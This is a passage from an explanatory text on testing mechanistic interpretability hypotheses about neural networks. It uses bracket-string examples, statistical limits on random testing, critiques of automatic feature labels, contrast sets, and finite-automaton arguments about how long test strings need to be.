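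Klayman and Ha also worked out which test is better when a researcher doesn't know how the hypothesis is wrong. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property of interest, and suppose that the hypothesis picks out a set of the same size. The set then includes as many wrong cases as it misses right ones. A positive test looks for a wrong inclusion among a share p of all cases, while a negative test looks for a missed case among the remaining 1 − p. Therefore:

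chance that a positive test fails = chance that a negative test fails × (1 − p) / p

If p is 1 percent, a positive test is 99 times as likely as a negative test to find a counterexample. Klayman and Ha argue that people usually investigate uncommon things, such as a disease, so positive tests are often the better choice.

The calculation depends on the property being uncommon and on the hypothesis covering about as many inputs as the true rule. In Wason's task, the hypothesis covered far too few. The depth-tracking hypothesis also covers too few when the network follows the shallow rule, because the hypothesis predicts "yes" on 0.6 percent of random strings and the network returns "yes" on 3.2 percent. A researcher can check this without knowing the network's procedure by running the network on random strings and counting how often it returns "yes".

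Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task that suggests another remedy. The experimenter sorted triples into two named groups, DAX and MED, instead of saying whether each one fit the rule. Participants used even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the task much more often, because they treated each group as having its own rule and tested both. Someone studying a network could write down what makes it return "yes" and what makes it return "no", then look for exceptions to each.

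### How many random cases are enough

Random cases don't depend on a researcher's skill at choosing inputs, but it may take many of them to find a rare failure. Let e be the probability that an input drawn from D is a counterexample, so e is 1 minus the fidelity. If the draws are independent, the chance that n cases all pass is (1 − e)ⁿ.

For the depth-tracking hypothesis and a network that follows the shallow rule, e is 2.618 percent on strings of length 40. The second column below shows how often a false hypothesis would survive:

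| Random cases | Chance that all pass when e = 2.618% | Upper limit on e after no failures (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 45% |
| 20 | 59% | 14% |
| 100 | 7% | 3.0% |
| 113 | 5% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.3% |

The researcher would see all five strings match 88 percent of the time even though the hypothesis is wrong. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure requires testing 113 random strings.

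The last column answers the reverse question, which is how large e could be if a researcher has seen no failures. The usual method is to find the value of e at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation is good for 100 cases, where it gives 3 percent, but poor for five, where it gives 60 percent instead of 45.

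The 95 percent describes the method, not the probability that this particular hypothesis is good. If e were above the limit, a run with no failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the researcher fixed the number of cases in advance and reported all of them, so it is invalid if they discard a string because the output looked like a glitch.

The limit also applies only to the average failure rate over D. A thousand random strings of length 40 include only about six balanced ones. If the network passes on all thousand, its overall failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent, but its failure rate on balanced strings could plausibly be as high as 39 percent.

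Hand-picked cases give no such limit, because the chance that each one passes depends on how the researcher chose it and is not 1 − e. A network that followed the shallow rule would pass all 62 strings of up to five symbols, but fail on 81 percent of the length-40 strings that meet the rule's conditions. Those 62 passes therefore don't justify using the rule of three to conclude that e is below 5 percent. Testing whatever strings come to mind has the same problem, since people tend to think of short and tidy ones.

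### Labels that fit only their own examples

Researchers who study parts of a network often choose cases that are nearly guaranteed to match their explanation. They collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, look for something those inputs have in common, and take that as the neuron's meaning.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports that this method produced the conflicting interpretations of BERT mentioned earlier. Of 164,246 questions from Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels included descriptions of people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Across four data sets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct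 patterns per neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked at random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons with no expected meaning. Both annotators found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets of ten top sentences for random directions, compared with 80 percent for neurons and 14 percent for sentences chosen at random. A pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the neuron has a special role. Random directions show patterns partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar internal values, so the top sentences for any direction tend to resemble each other.

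BERT is now an old and small model, and many researchers have moved from studying neurons to studying features. They get features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature fires on a piece of text when its value there is above zero. A dictionary may have millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model write a short label for each one based on the texts where it fires most strongly.

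Inputs that make a feature fire can show that its label is too narrow, but never that it is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on pictures of pets. The labels "pet" and "animal" both cover every such picture, so both get a perfect score for recall, the share of firing cases that a label covers. To separate them, a researcher needs pictures of animals that aren't pets. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report that automatic labels tend to be too broad. They test labels on sentences that closely resemble the firing ones but don't make the feature fire, and find that these refute wrong labels more effectively.

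Recent checks of published labels have found many failures. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 200 random features from Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. For 155, the top examples had no coherent pattern. The published label was accurate for 23 of the remaining 45 and inaccurate for 22. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a feature labelled as web development instructions didn't fire at all on texts written to fit the label, but it responded to material about the Dart programming language. Another feature, labelled "third-person singular verbs", responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both papers promote their own labelling methods, and the two features in *SAEExplainer* illustrate its method succeeding, so they don't indicate how common such failures are.

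Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, report more favourable results. When a feature fails to fire on a text that fits its label, either the label or the feature could be at fault, which is Duhem's problem again. They avoided labels by showing a language model 15 texts on which a feature fired and asking for ten similar ones. Most features fired reliably on the new texts, but of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to trigger a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of other real examples, so bad test texts probably don't explain most of the failures. However, filtering had removed about four fifths of the features originally sampled, including the rarest.

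More ambitious labels seem to do worse. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Some researchers had interpreted such features as signs of reasoning itself, but the features might instead respond to words like "wait" and "let", which are common in written reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the candidate features, depending on the model, layer and data set.

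Ma and colleagues used a language model to search for counterexamples to the remaining candidates they analysed. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still made the features fire, such as a chatty complaint about a coffee machine, and reworded real reasoning so that the features stopped firing. No candidate passed every test. The tests were strict, since the researchers tried several ways of inserting words and counted the strongest effect for each feature. The results show that these features don't track reasoning alone, but a feature could still respond partly to reasoning and partly to the words that usually accompany it.

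Passing tests on fresh examples doesn't establish a hypothesis if too many rival hypotheses would also pass. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which some components stayed random. The trained ones scored 0.90 for interpretability and the partly random ones 0.87, so a high score is little evidence that training found meaningful features.

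McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, shows that a correct label can also fit many features. Among 722 features that experts had labelled by hand, 82.1 percent shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". A successful prediction from that label is evidence that a feature responds to plural nouns, but not that it is the particular feature a model uses for some task. The 82.1 percent figure is probably inflated because the collection concentrates on a few areas of grammar, and McCann's feature counts for the two models don't quite add up to 722.

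*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is selected texts on which the feature fires. It rates the evidence as moderate if the label predicts whether the feature fires on unseen examples, both positive and negative. Stronger evidence must include difficult negative examples and show that the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

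### The case for small tests

None of this makes a small test worthless. One case on which the rivals fail can outweigh a thousand that they pass, because the thousand have a likelihood ratio of 1. Two strings are enough to separate depth tracking from four simple rivals:

| Procedure | `(())` | `())(()` |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks depth | yes | no |
| Follows the shallow rule | yes | yes |
| Returns "yes" when the counts are equal | yes | yes |
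| Always returns "yes" | yes | yes |
| Always returns "no" | no | no |

If the network returns "yes" and then "no", only depth tracking fits both answers. If the network departs from its usual mechanism 1 percent of the time, the two answers together multiply the odds of depth tracking over each rival hypothesis by 99.

The pair can rule out only rival rules that the researcher has thought of. Suppose a network follows the shallow rule but has also learned to return "no" whenever a string starts with `())`. It gives the right answer on both strings but returns "yes" on `(()))(()`, which is unbalanced. Passing n random cases without a failure limits the total failure rate from all rivals, including those nobody has imagined, but only to about 3/n.

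## Choosing inputs that separate rival hypotheses

A separating input is one on which a hypothesis and a rival predict different outputs. To find one, a researcher first has to write the rival down. The whole procedure goes in this order:

1. Write the hypothesis as a program that takes an input and returns the predicted output.
2. Write the simplest rival programs that fit the same observations.
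3. Search for inputs on which the programs disagree.
4. Record every program's predictions for those inputs, including predicted mistakes.
5. Run the network.
6. Drop or revise any program that predicted the wrong output.
7. Test the surviving program on fresh inputs.

Writing the hypothesis as a program often exposes a gap in it. Someone who believes that a network tracks depth may not have decided what happens when the depth falls below zero and then returns to zero. A program that keeps a running depth but checks only that it ends at zero returns "yes" on `)(`, and it gives the same answer as comparing the counts of opening and closing brackets on every input.

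An easy way to write rival hypotheses is to delete parts of the original. For example, deleting the check for negative depth from the depth-tracking program leaves the equal-counts rule, and deleting the check on the final depth instead leaves a rule that accepts `((`. Other rivals come from asking which shortcuts would have scored well on the training data.

### The procedure on bracket strings

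Suppose a network returns "yes" on `(())` and "no" on `(()`, and the researcher hypothesizes that it compares the counts of `(` and `)`. Three stricter programs fit the same two observations. The first also requires the string to start with `(`. The second, the shallow rule, further requires it to end with `)`. The third tracks nesting depth.

| String | Equal counts | Equal counts, starts open | Shallow rule | Tracks depth |
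|---|---|---|---|---|
| `)(` | yes | no | no | no |
| `())(` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `())(()` | yes | yes | yes | no |

A computer can find these strings by running the four programs on all 126 strings of up to six symbols. Of the 64 strings of length six, only `())(()` separates the shallow rule from true balance. The shallow rule fixes the first and last symbols and leaves two of each bracket for the four positions in between. Five of the six ways to arrange those brackets give a balanced string.

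Each program predicts a different column of answers, so the three outputs identify which of the four is right, if any of them is. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, but only four appear in the table. If the network returned "yes", "no", "yes", all four programs would be wrong.

Suppose the answers are "no", "no", "yes". The shallow rule correctly predicted all three, including the network's mistake. The researcher can then test it on fresh inputs by building longer separating strings directly. For length 40, they put `(` at the start and `)` at the end, shuffle 19 of each bracket in between, and keep the string if its depth falls below zero. About 81 percent of shuffles qualify, compared with 2.6 percent of random strings.

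If all three answers are "no", they fit both depth tracking and the earlier variant of the shallow rule that returns "no" on strings starting with `())`. New strings can separate the two. On 100 separating strings of length 40, depth tracking predicts 100 "no" answers, while the variant predicts only about 30.

Real networks do split this way. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on bracket strings for which the equal-counts rule and the true-balance rule always give the same answer. Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of that kind. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts but the wrong order. Sixty-six networks answered "yes" every time, as the equal-counts rule predicts, and only three answered "no" every time. Another 25 answered "no" on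 at least 90 percent of the strings. Many networks followed neither rule perfectly, so testing them on a single separating string could easily have been misleading.

### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one small way. For example, swapping the third and fourth symbols of `()()()` gives `())(()`. The length, the counts and the two end symbols stay the same, so if the network's answer changes, the order of the brackets must be the cause. A "no" on `())(()` alone wouldn't show this, because the network might reject every input of that length.

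*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to small groups of edited examples. Experts take an item from a test set and change it slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. They don't look at any model's outputs while editing, because doing so would bias the set towards one model's quirks. For most of the ten data sets in the paper, each edit took one to three minutes.

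The results are dated, but they show what such pairs can reveal. On DROP, a reading test involving arithmetic, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the edited ones. Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the data sets and did only slightly worse on the edited items, so the edits had not simply made the questions harder.

One contrast set came close to identifying a mechanism. The "with" phrase describes the talks in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" but the demanding in "They demanded talks with great urgency". A sentence parser that scored 95.7 percent on a standard test got both versions right in only 17.3 percent of such pairs. Gardner and colleagues concluded that its choice depended on the words "demanded talks with" and little on what came next.

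"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" says that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Failing one shows that a model gets something wrong near the original example, but passing doesn't show that it gets everything nearby right, because nobody can write every possible edit.

Each rival hypothesis describes a program that the network might be running. To test one hypothesis against another, the researcher should choose input edits that change one program's output but not the other's, whether or not the correct answer changes.

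A pair can also include a control on which the rivals agree. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) tested whether a small language model chooses a pronoun to match a name. After "Sue cried because", the matching pronoun is "she", but "he" is more common in the training text. After "Tom cried because", "he" is both the matching pronoun and the more common one. Early in training, the model got 94 percent of the items like "Sue" right. Later it got almost none of them right, but still got all the items like "Tom" right. Without the control, they couldn't have told whether the model had lost the gender rule or had stopped producing sensible pronouns at all.

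### Boundary values and near-ties

Boundary values lie just on either side of the point where a program's answer changes. For depth tracking, they include strings whose depth drops to −1 for a single step. For a transformer that averages +1 and −1 over the whole string, one example is a string with 21 opening and 19 closing brackets, where the average is only 0.05. A network that carries out the procedure imprecisely should fail on such inputs first.

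Two monthly challenges from ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, show how near-ties in the input can correct a hypothesis. Participants in each had to explain a small transformer. One transformer sorted lists of numbers, and its attention heads appeared to attend to the smallest number larger than the current one and copy it. But when three numbers x < y < z were close together, x often attended more to z than to y. In those cases, the copying hypothesis predicts that the network will skip y and output z, but the network correctly output y.

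The explanation is in what the heads copied. Attending to a number also raised the scores of slightly smaller numbers and lowered those of slightly larger ones. Take some invented figures. Full attention to y adds 4 to y's score and subtracts 1 from z's, while full attention to z adds 4 to z's score and 2 to y's. If 45 percent of the attention goes to y and 55 percent to z, then:

score of y = 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 2 = 2.9

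score of z = 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 1 = 1.75

The network outputs y even though z gets more attention. Testing only widely spaced numbers would have given no reason to look for this. The network did fail on lists with unusually large gaps, which were rare in its training data.

The other network classified the running sum of a sequence as negative, zero or positive. Its single attention head computed the running mean by weighting every number so far equally. The mean has the same sign as the sum, which suggests the simple hypothesis that the network gets its answer directly from the mean. But a sum of 1 after 20 numbers gives a mean of only 0.05, and with the attention head alone, the output was usually "zero" for means that small. The full network got these cases right because a few neurons in the next layer responded sharply to small positive or negative means. The simple hypothesis and one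 that includes these neurons predict the same answers on sequences with large means.

Near misses also seem to matter during training. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied the same choice between equal counts and true balance. They calculated which training strings would most favour one rule over the other, and found that these strings were almost balanced or had almost equal counts. Changing how often such strings appeared shifted the proportion of networks that learned each rule.

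### Templated tests

A template is a pattern with slots, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", from which a program can generate hundreds of test inputs. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a method called CheckList around templates and systematic edits. It uses three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test checks simple examples of one ability, such as handling "I didn't love the food".
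- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city's name with another in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the output a known way. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its rating more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues used their CheckList method to test BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models adapted to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Their accuracies were almost equal, at 91.1 and 91.3 percent respectively. One template paired questions about a person's life before and after taking a job, which have different meanings. BERT failed on every pair and RoBERTa on none. On pairs such as "Is Jordan Perry an advisor?" and "Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor?", RoBERTa failed 96.8 percent of the time and BERT 61.8 percent. In a user study, practitioners who used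 CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs.

CheckList compares a model's outputs with what the model should do. To test a mechanistic hypothesis, the researcher instead compares them with what the hypothesized program predicts. The shallow rule predicts that shuffling everything between the first and last brackets will never change the answer, and that replacing the final `)` with `(` will turn every "yes" into "no". Depth tracking predicts the same effect for the replacement but doesn't predict that shuffling will leave the answer unchanged, so only the shuffles can distinguish the two hypotheses.

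### Automated search for disagreement

When there are too many inputs to enumerate, an algorithm can search for ones on which the hypotheses disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) describes such a search for models of human vision. It starts from an image of random noise and gradually changes it until two models classify it differently. A person then says what they see, and the answer counts against at least one model because it can't match both. Someone studying a network can run the same search on two candidate programs, then compare their outputs with the network's.

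A search can also compare a hypothesis directly with the network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this with finite automata, which are programs that move between a fixed number of states as they read symbols. The method constructs an automaton and compares it with a rough map of the network's hidden states. When the two disagree on a string, the method runs the network on it to see which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, the method uses the string as a counterexample to revise it. If the map is wrong, the method makes it more detailed and searches again.

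Weiss and colleagues applied this to a network that classified strings of letters and brackets by whether the brackets balanced. The network had 100 percent accuracy on about 44,600 training strings. Most counterexamples extended the automaton to brackets nested one level deeper. One was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, a mistake that random sampling never found. Another network recognised simple email addresses and was perfect on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search found in under two seconds that this network accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

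For language models, researchers often search a large pool of prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases of three published circuits, meaning the inputs on which the circuit's output probabilities were furthest from the full model's. They combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 altered prompts that supplied the values for everything outside the circuit. For GPT-2 small's name-completion task, many of the worst cases involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace. This fits a later finding by Zhang and colleagues that the object in the sentence affects which name the model picks.

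A circuit for choosing a year later than a given one held up better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. These cases mostly combined a late year, such as one ending in 94, with replacement values from a year ending in 01. The two researchers say they could have predicted this, since few two-digit numbers are larger than 94 and nearly all are larger than 01. A worst case that follows from the hypothesis is much weaker evidence against it than one nobody can explain.

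### Reading the results

Each run has two facts to compare, which are whether the hypothesis predicted a correct answer and whether the network gave one. For the shallow rule, the four possible outcomes are:

| | Hypothesis predicts a correct answer | Hypothesis predicts a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Network is right | Weak support. Example: "yes" on `(())` | Counterexample. Example: "no" on `())(()` |
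| Network is wrong | Counterexample. Example: "yes" on `(()` | Strong support. Example: "yes" on `())(()` |

If a hypothesis predicts a mistake and the network makes it, that is strong support. The likelihood ratio is large because the obvious rival, that the network does the task correctly, predicts the right answer. The mistake must also be the specific one predicted. A yes-or-no task has only one wrong answer, but if a hypothesis about addition predicts 135 because of a missed carry, an output of 972 counts against it.

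When a hypothesis predicts a mistake, a correct answer is as much a counterexample as an unexpected error. People misread this outcome most easily because the network did well. The sorting network's correct answers on close numbers were counterexamples of this kind and led to a better account of what the heads copied.

Published examples of predicted failures are still fairly uncommon. Li and colleagues point to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies a counting task in a language model. The paper uses the model's attention patterns to propose a specific way the model could fail, then tests the idea with a kind of visual illusion.

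### What to do with an anomaly

Suppose the shallow rule predicts a mistake on each of 100 fresh strings, and the network makes 96 of them. This is much stronger evidence against depth tracking, which predicted no mistakes, than against the shallow rule. But the shallow rule didn't predict the network's four correct answers, which could have several causes.

The test may be faulty, so the researcher should rerun the four strings, confirm that the network received the intended symbols, and recompute the predictions. It helps to decide in advance what would make a test invalid, since people tend to look for faults only when they dislike the result. Li and Sreedhar set such conditions before reading their data. In one experiment, they edited the training text to weaken the pronoun rule and predicted that the model would lose it. The model lost the rule in all three runs, but in two of them the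 edit also damaged unrelated abilities, so they marked the prediction "unscoreable", although counting it would have helped their case.

Anomalies may occur because the network carries out the claimed procedure imprecisely. If so, the network's scores for "yes" and "no" should be nearly equal on those inputs, and anomalies should be more common near the boundaries where the procedure's answer changes. Imprecision is a poor explanation if the network confidently gives an answer that the procedure doesn't predict.

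The input may also be unlike anything in training. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 18 of the 270 bracket networks classified the separating strings by their first symbol alone, returning "yes" if it was `(`. They couldn't have been using this rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the unbalanced ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to remove unused mechanisms.

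So an unusual input can reveal a procedure that has no visible effect in normal use. This refutes the hypothesis that the network always compares the counts, but not the hypothesis that it does so on strings like those in training. To find out whether unfamiliarity is the cause, the researcher can test other unusual inputs for which the rival hypotheses predict the same output, and see whether the network also behaves oddly there.

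If none of these explanations fits, the hypothesis is probably wrong. The researcher should look for a property that the anomalies share, write it down, and generate more inputs that have it. If the four strings all start with `())` and the network also returns "no" on 50 new separating strings that start this way, the hypothesis doesn't account for a systematic exception.

### Narrowing a claim and confirming it

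After a counterexample, a researcher can often save a hypothesis by narrowing it. This is legitimate if anyone can tell, before running an input, whether the narrower claim covers it, and if that claim still makes predictions that could fail. For example, "The network follows the shallow rule unless the string starts with `())`" meets both conditions. Making an exception for "some unusual strings" would fail both, because any future failure could be called unusual.

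A precise limit can also make a claim impossible to test against its rival. Suppose someone believes that a network tracks depth, sees it return "yes" on `())(()`, and narrows the claim to "it tracks depth on strings of up to five symbols". Outputs can't distinguish this claim from the shallow rule, because the two agree on every string that short. A narrowed claim should still cover some inputs on which the rivals disagree.

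The reason a hypothesis failed should also shape the next one. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs AI agents that explain parts of a network to do this. If tests have refuted an agent's earlier hypotheses, it must say why those hypotheses failed and use the reasons to constrain its next one.

The record should also show that the original claim failed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people merge trained models, the researchers kept every version of their plan. They revised it after the first main result, but the revision applied only to later experiments and didn't change the earlier verdict. Of their fourteen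 recorded predictions, seven held, four failed and three had mixed results, which makes the record more believable than a paper in which every prediction succeeds.

A revised hypothesis must be tested on new inputs because it has already been fitted to the old ones. The researcher wrote the exception for `())` to match the four anomalies, so that match is guaranteed. Before the confirming test, the researcher should freeze the program, the method of generating inputs, and the failure rate at which they would reject the hypothesis. If the test leads to another revision, the next version must be tested on new inputs too.

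Claims about a network's parts require fixing more settings in advance. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small's name task using 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. He summarised each circuit by whether it was mostly in early, middle or late layers and how many of the model's components it involved. Two randomly chosen circuits had different summaries 73.2 percent of the time. Much of this disagreement came from differences in size, but even among circuits with the same number of connections between components, the layer category differed in 27 percent of pairs. The study covers one model and one task, but a researcher who can choose settings after seeing the results could probably find some that support a favourite hypothesis.

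Fresh inputs from the same generator leave the same cases untested. For example, only about one in 70,000 shuffled strings of length 40 reaches a depth of 15. A network that follows the shallow rule except on deeply nested strings would almost certainly pass a test on 1,000 shuffled strings, so the confirming set should include strings built another way, such as by deliberately nesting many brackets.

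## Short, medium and long test sequences

The length of a test string limits which failures it can reveal. A balanced string of 20 brackets can nest them at most ten deep, so it can't show that a network's depth counter stops working at a depth of 15.

### What each length is for

Short strings are few enough to test completely, and a computer can easily run all 2,097,150 bracket strings of one to 20 symbols. A researcher can also trace the shortest ones by hand, comparing the depth after each symbol with the network's hidden state to find where a wrong answer begins. The more different symbols a network reads, the shorter the strings must be to test them all. One network that Weiss and colleagues studied read 26 letters as well as the two brackets, so there were over 17 million possible strings of five symbols.

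Medium strings have the same lengths as the training strings. They test how the parts of a procedure work together, such as a depth tracker's counter and its flag for drops below zero. In a string of 40 symbols, the depth might drop below zero at the third symbol, recover, and end at zero, so the network has to keep the flag set for 37 more symbols while the counter keeps changing. Failures at training lengths are the easiest to interpret, because an unfamiliar length can't be the cause.

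Long strings go beyond the training lengths. They can expose four problems that barely affect shorter ones:

- Forgetting is the gradual loss of stored information. If a network multiplies a stored value by 0.999 at each step, 95 percent of it remains after 50 steps but only 37 percent after 1,000.
- Drift is a build-up of small errors. Suppose a counter adds 1 for each `(` and subtracts 1.002 for each `)`. A balanced string of 50 symbols leaves it at −0.05, which is easy to treat as zero. A balanced string of 1,000 leaves it at −1, as if one closing bracket had no partner.
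- Saturation happens when an internal value reaches its maximum. If a depth counter can't go above 20, then 25 opening brackets followed by 20 closing ones bring it back to zero, although the true depth is 5.
- A position limit comes from how a network represents places in a sequence. Many transformers learn a separate list of numbers for each position, and the list for position 200 stays untrained if no training string was that long.

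### A network with a ten-token memory

Suppose a network reads three kinds of token. The tokens `0` and `1` write that bit, and `.` means "ignore". The task is to report the last bit written, or 0 if there was no write. But the network uses only the last ten tokens, so it reports the last bit written within them, or 0 if they contain no write. In the test data, each token is a write with probability 1/4, and both bits are equally likely.

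The network is perfect on strings of up to ten tokens. On a longer string of n tokens, it makes a mistake when the last ten are all `.`, the earlier n − 10 contain a write, and the latest of those writes was a 1. Therefore:

error rate = 0.75^10 × (1 − 0.75^(n−10)) × 1/2

| Total length | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 11 | 99.3% |
| 15 | 97.9% |
| 30 | 97.2% |
| 1,000 | 97.2% |

As n grows, accuracy settles at 1 − 0.75^10 / 2, or 97.2 percent. Random strings of 1,000 tokens reveal almost nothing that random strings of 30 don't, because the extra tokens mostly come before the last write. What matters is the gap, which here is the number of ignored tokens after that write. Dividing long random strings into slices by gap and by the last bit written shows where all the errors are:

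| Slice | Share of long strings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0 to 9 | 94.4% | 100% |
| Gap of 10 or more, last write was 0 | 2.8% | 100% |
| Gap of 10 or more, last write was 1 | 2.8% | 0% |

The network is right on a 1,000-token string that ends in `1.` but wrong on the 11-token string `1..........`. It is also right on `0..........`, but only because 0 is its default answer, so testing long gaps only after a written 0 would miss the failure.

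Random tests get much worse at finding errors as the network's memory gets longer. A network with a 30-token memory would be 99.99 percent accurate on long random strings, so a tester would need about 33,500 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding an error. A tester who instead started with a single 1 and added ignored tokens one at a time would find the failure on the 31st string.

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) separated the distance between matching brackets from total string length in their scoring. They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with learned gates that control how much stored information to keep at each step, on strings with two types of bracket. The networks had to choose the right type of closing bracket. Most brackets are close to their partners, so an ordinary average would mainly reflect accuracy over short distances.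 The researchers therefore calculated accuracy separately for each distance and then averaged those figures.

All the networks were perfect at training lengths. On strings about ten times as long, those trained to predict where a string ends scored between 0.60 and 0.68, depending on the nesting depth, while those trained without an end marker scored between 0.86 and 0.98. In the first group, the hidden state shifted steadily with position, and on long strings it moved outside the range it had covered in training. Newman and colleagues suspect that the networks' updates break down there. If so, the problem depends more on total length than on gap. The training strings had at least 88 symbols, so a string of six would also have been unfamiliar.

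### When short strings are enough

If a hypothesis matches the network on every short string, this proves it right for strings of any length, provided that both are finite automata (programs with a fixed number of states) and the researcher knows a limit on the number of states. If two automata with m and n states differ on any string, they differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. *Remarks on Separating Words* (2011) gives this as the best possible general bound.

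The proof, which follows a lemma in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025), sorts states into ever finer groups:

1. Put the states of both automata in one list. A string separates two states if reading it from one leads to "yes" and reading it from the other leads to "no".
2. Place two states in the same group if no string of up to i symbols separates them. At i = 0 there are at most two groups, the "yes" states and the "no" states. If there is only one group, the automata always agree.
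3. Increase i by one at a time. Groups can split but never merge.
4. If no group splits between i and i + 1, none will ever split again. To see why, take a string of i + 2 symbols that separates states p and q. Its first symbol leads from p and q to two new states, which the remaining i + 1 symbols separate. Since nothing split, some string of at most i symbols also separates the new states. Adding the first symbol back gives a string of at most i + 1 symbols that separates p and q, so they were already in different groups.
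5. There are m + n states, so there can't be more than m + n groups. Starting from two, the groups can split at most m + n − 2 times. By then, the process has separated every pair that any string can separate, including the two starting states.

In the memory example, the correct procedure needs two states, one for each possible last bit. The network needs 11. One gives the answer 0, and the other ten record that the last write was a 1 and came between zero and nine tokens ago. The bound is 2 + 11 − 2 = 11, and the shortest string on which the network and the correct procedure differ, `1..........`, has 11 tokens. It is the only one of the 177,147 strings of that length that the network gets wrong.

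A simpler argument in *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) bounds the length only by the square of the number of states. With 13 states in total, that would mean testing all strings of up to 169 tokens, which is too many to run.

Passing every test proves less without an upper bound on the network's number of states. If a network matches the two-state procedure on every string of up to L tokens, then any automaton that behaves like the network but differs from the procedure must have more than L states. Testing up to L = 20 in this task requires about 5.2 billion strings, and a network that remembers only the last 20 tokens would still pass them all.

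Recurrent networks rarely have a useful limit on their number of states, because in theory the numbers in the hidden state could take infinitely many values. A computer stores each number with limited precision, but 50 numbers of 32 bits each still allow 2^1600 combinations. A hypothesis may also require infinitely many states. For example, exact depth tracking isn't a finite automaton, because the depth can grow without limit, so the bound covers only versions that track depth up to a fixed maximum.

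### Extracting an automaton from a network

A researcher can try to build an automaton from the network's outputs without assuming a number of states. The method by Weiss and colleagues, which compares a proposed automaton with a map of the hidden states, gets its proposals from L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L* keeps a table with beginnings of strings as rows and endings as columns. Each cell holds the network's output for that beginning followed by that ending. If two beginnings have identical rows, L* treats them as the same state. When adding any symbol to any state's beginning produces a row already in the table, L* proposes an automaton. If there is a counterexample, L* uses it to add a new ending as a column.

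For the ten-token network, L* would first propose the correct two-state procedure, because no ending in its table distinguishes `1` from `1.`. An ending of nine ignored tokens does distinguish them, since the network then answers 1 for `1` and 0 for `1.`. But L* wouldn't try this ending until someone supplied a counterexample such as `1..........`, so the quality of the result depends on the search for counterexamples.

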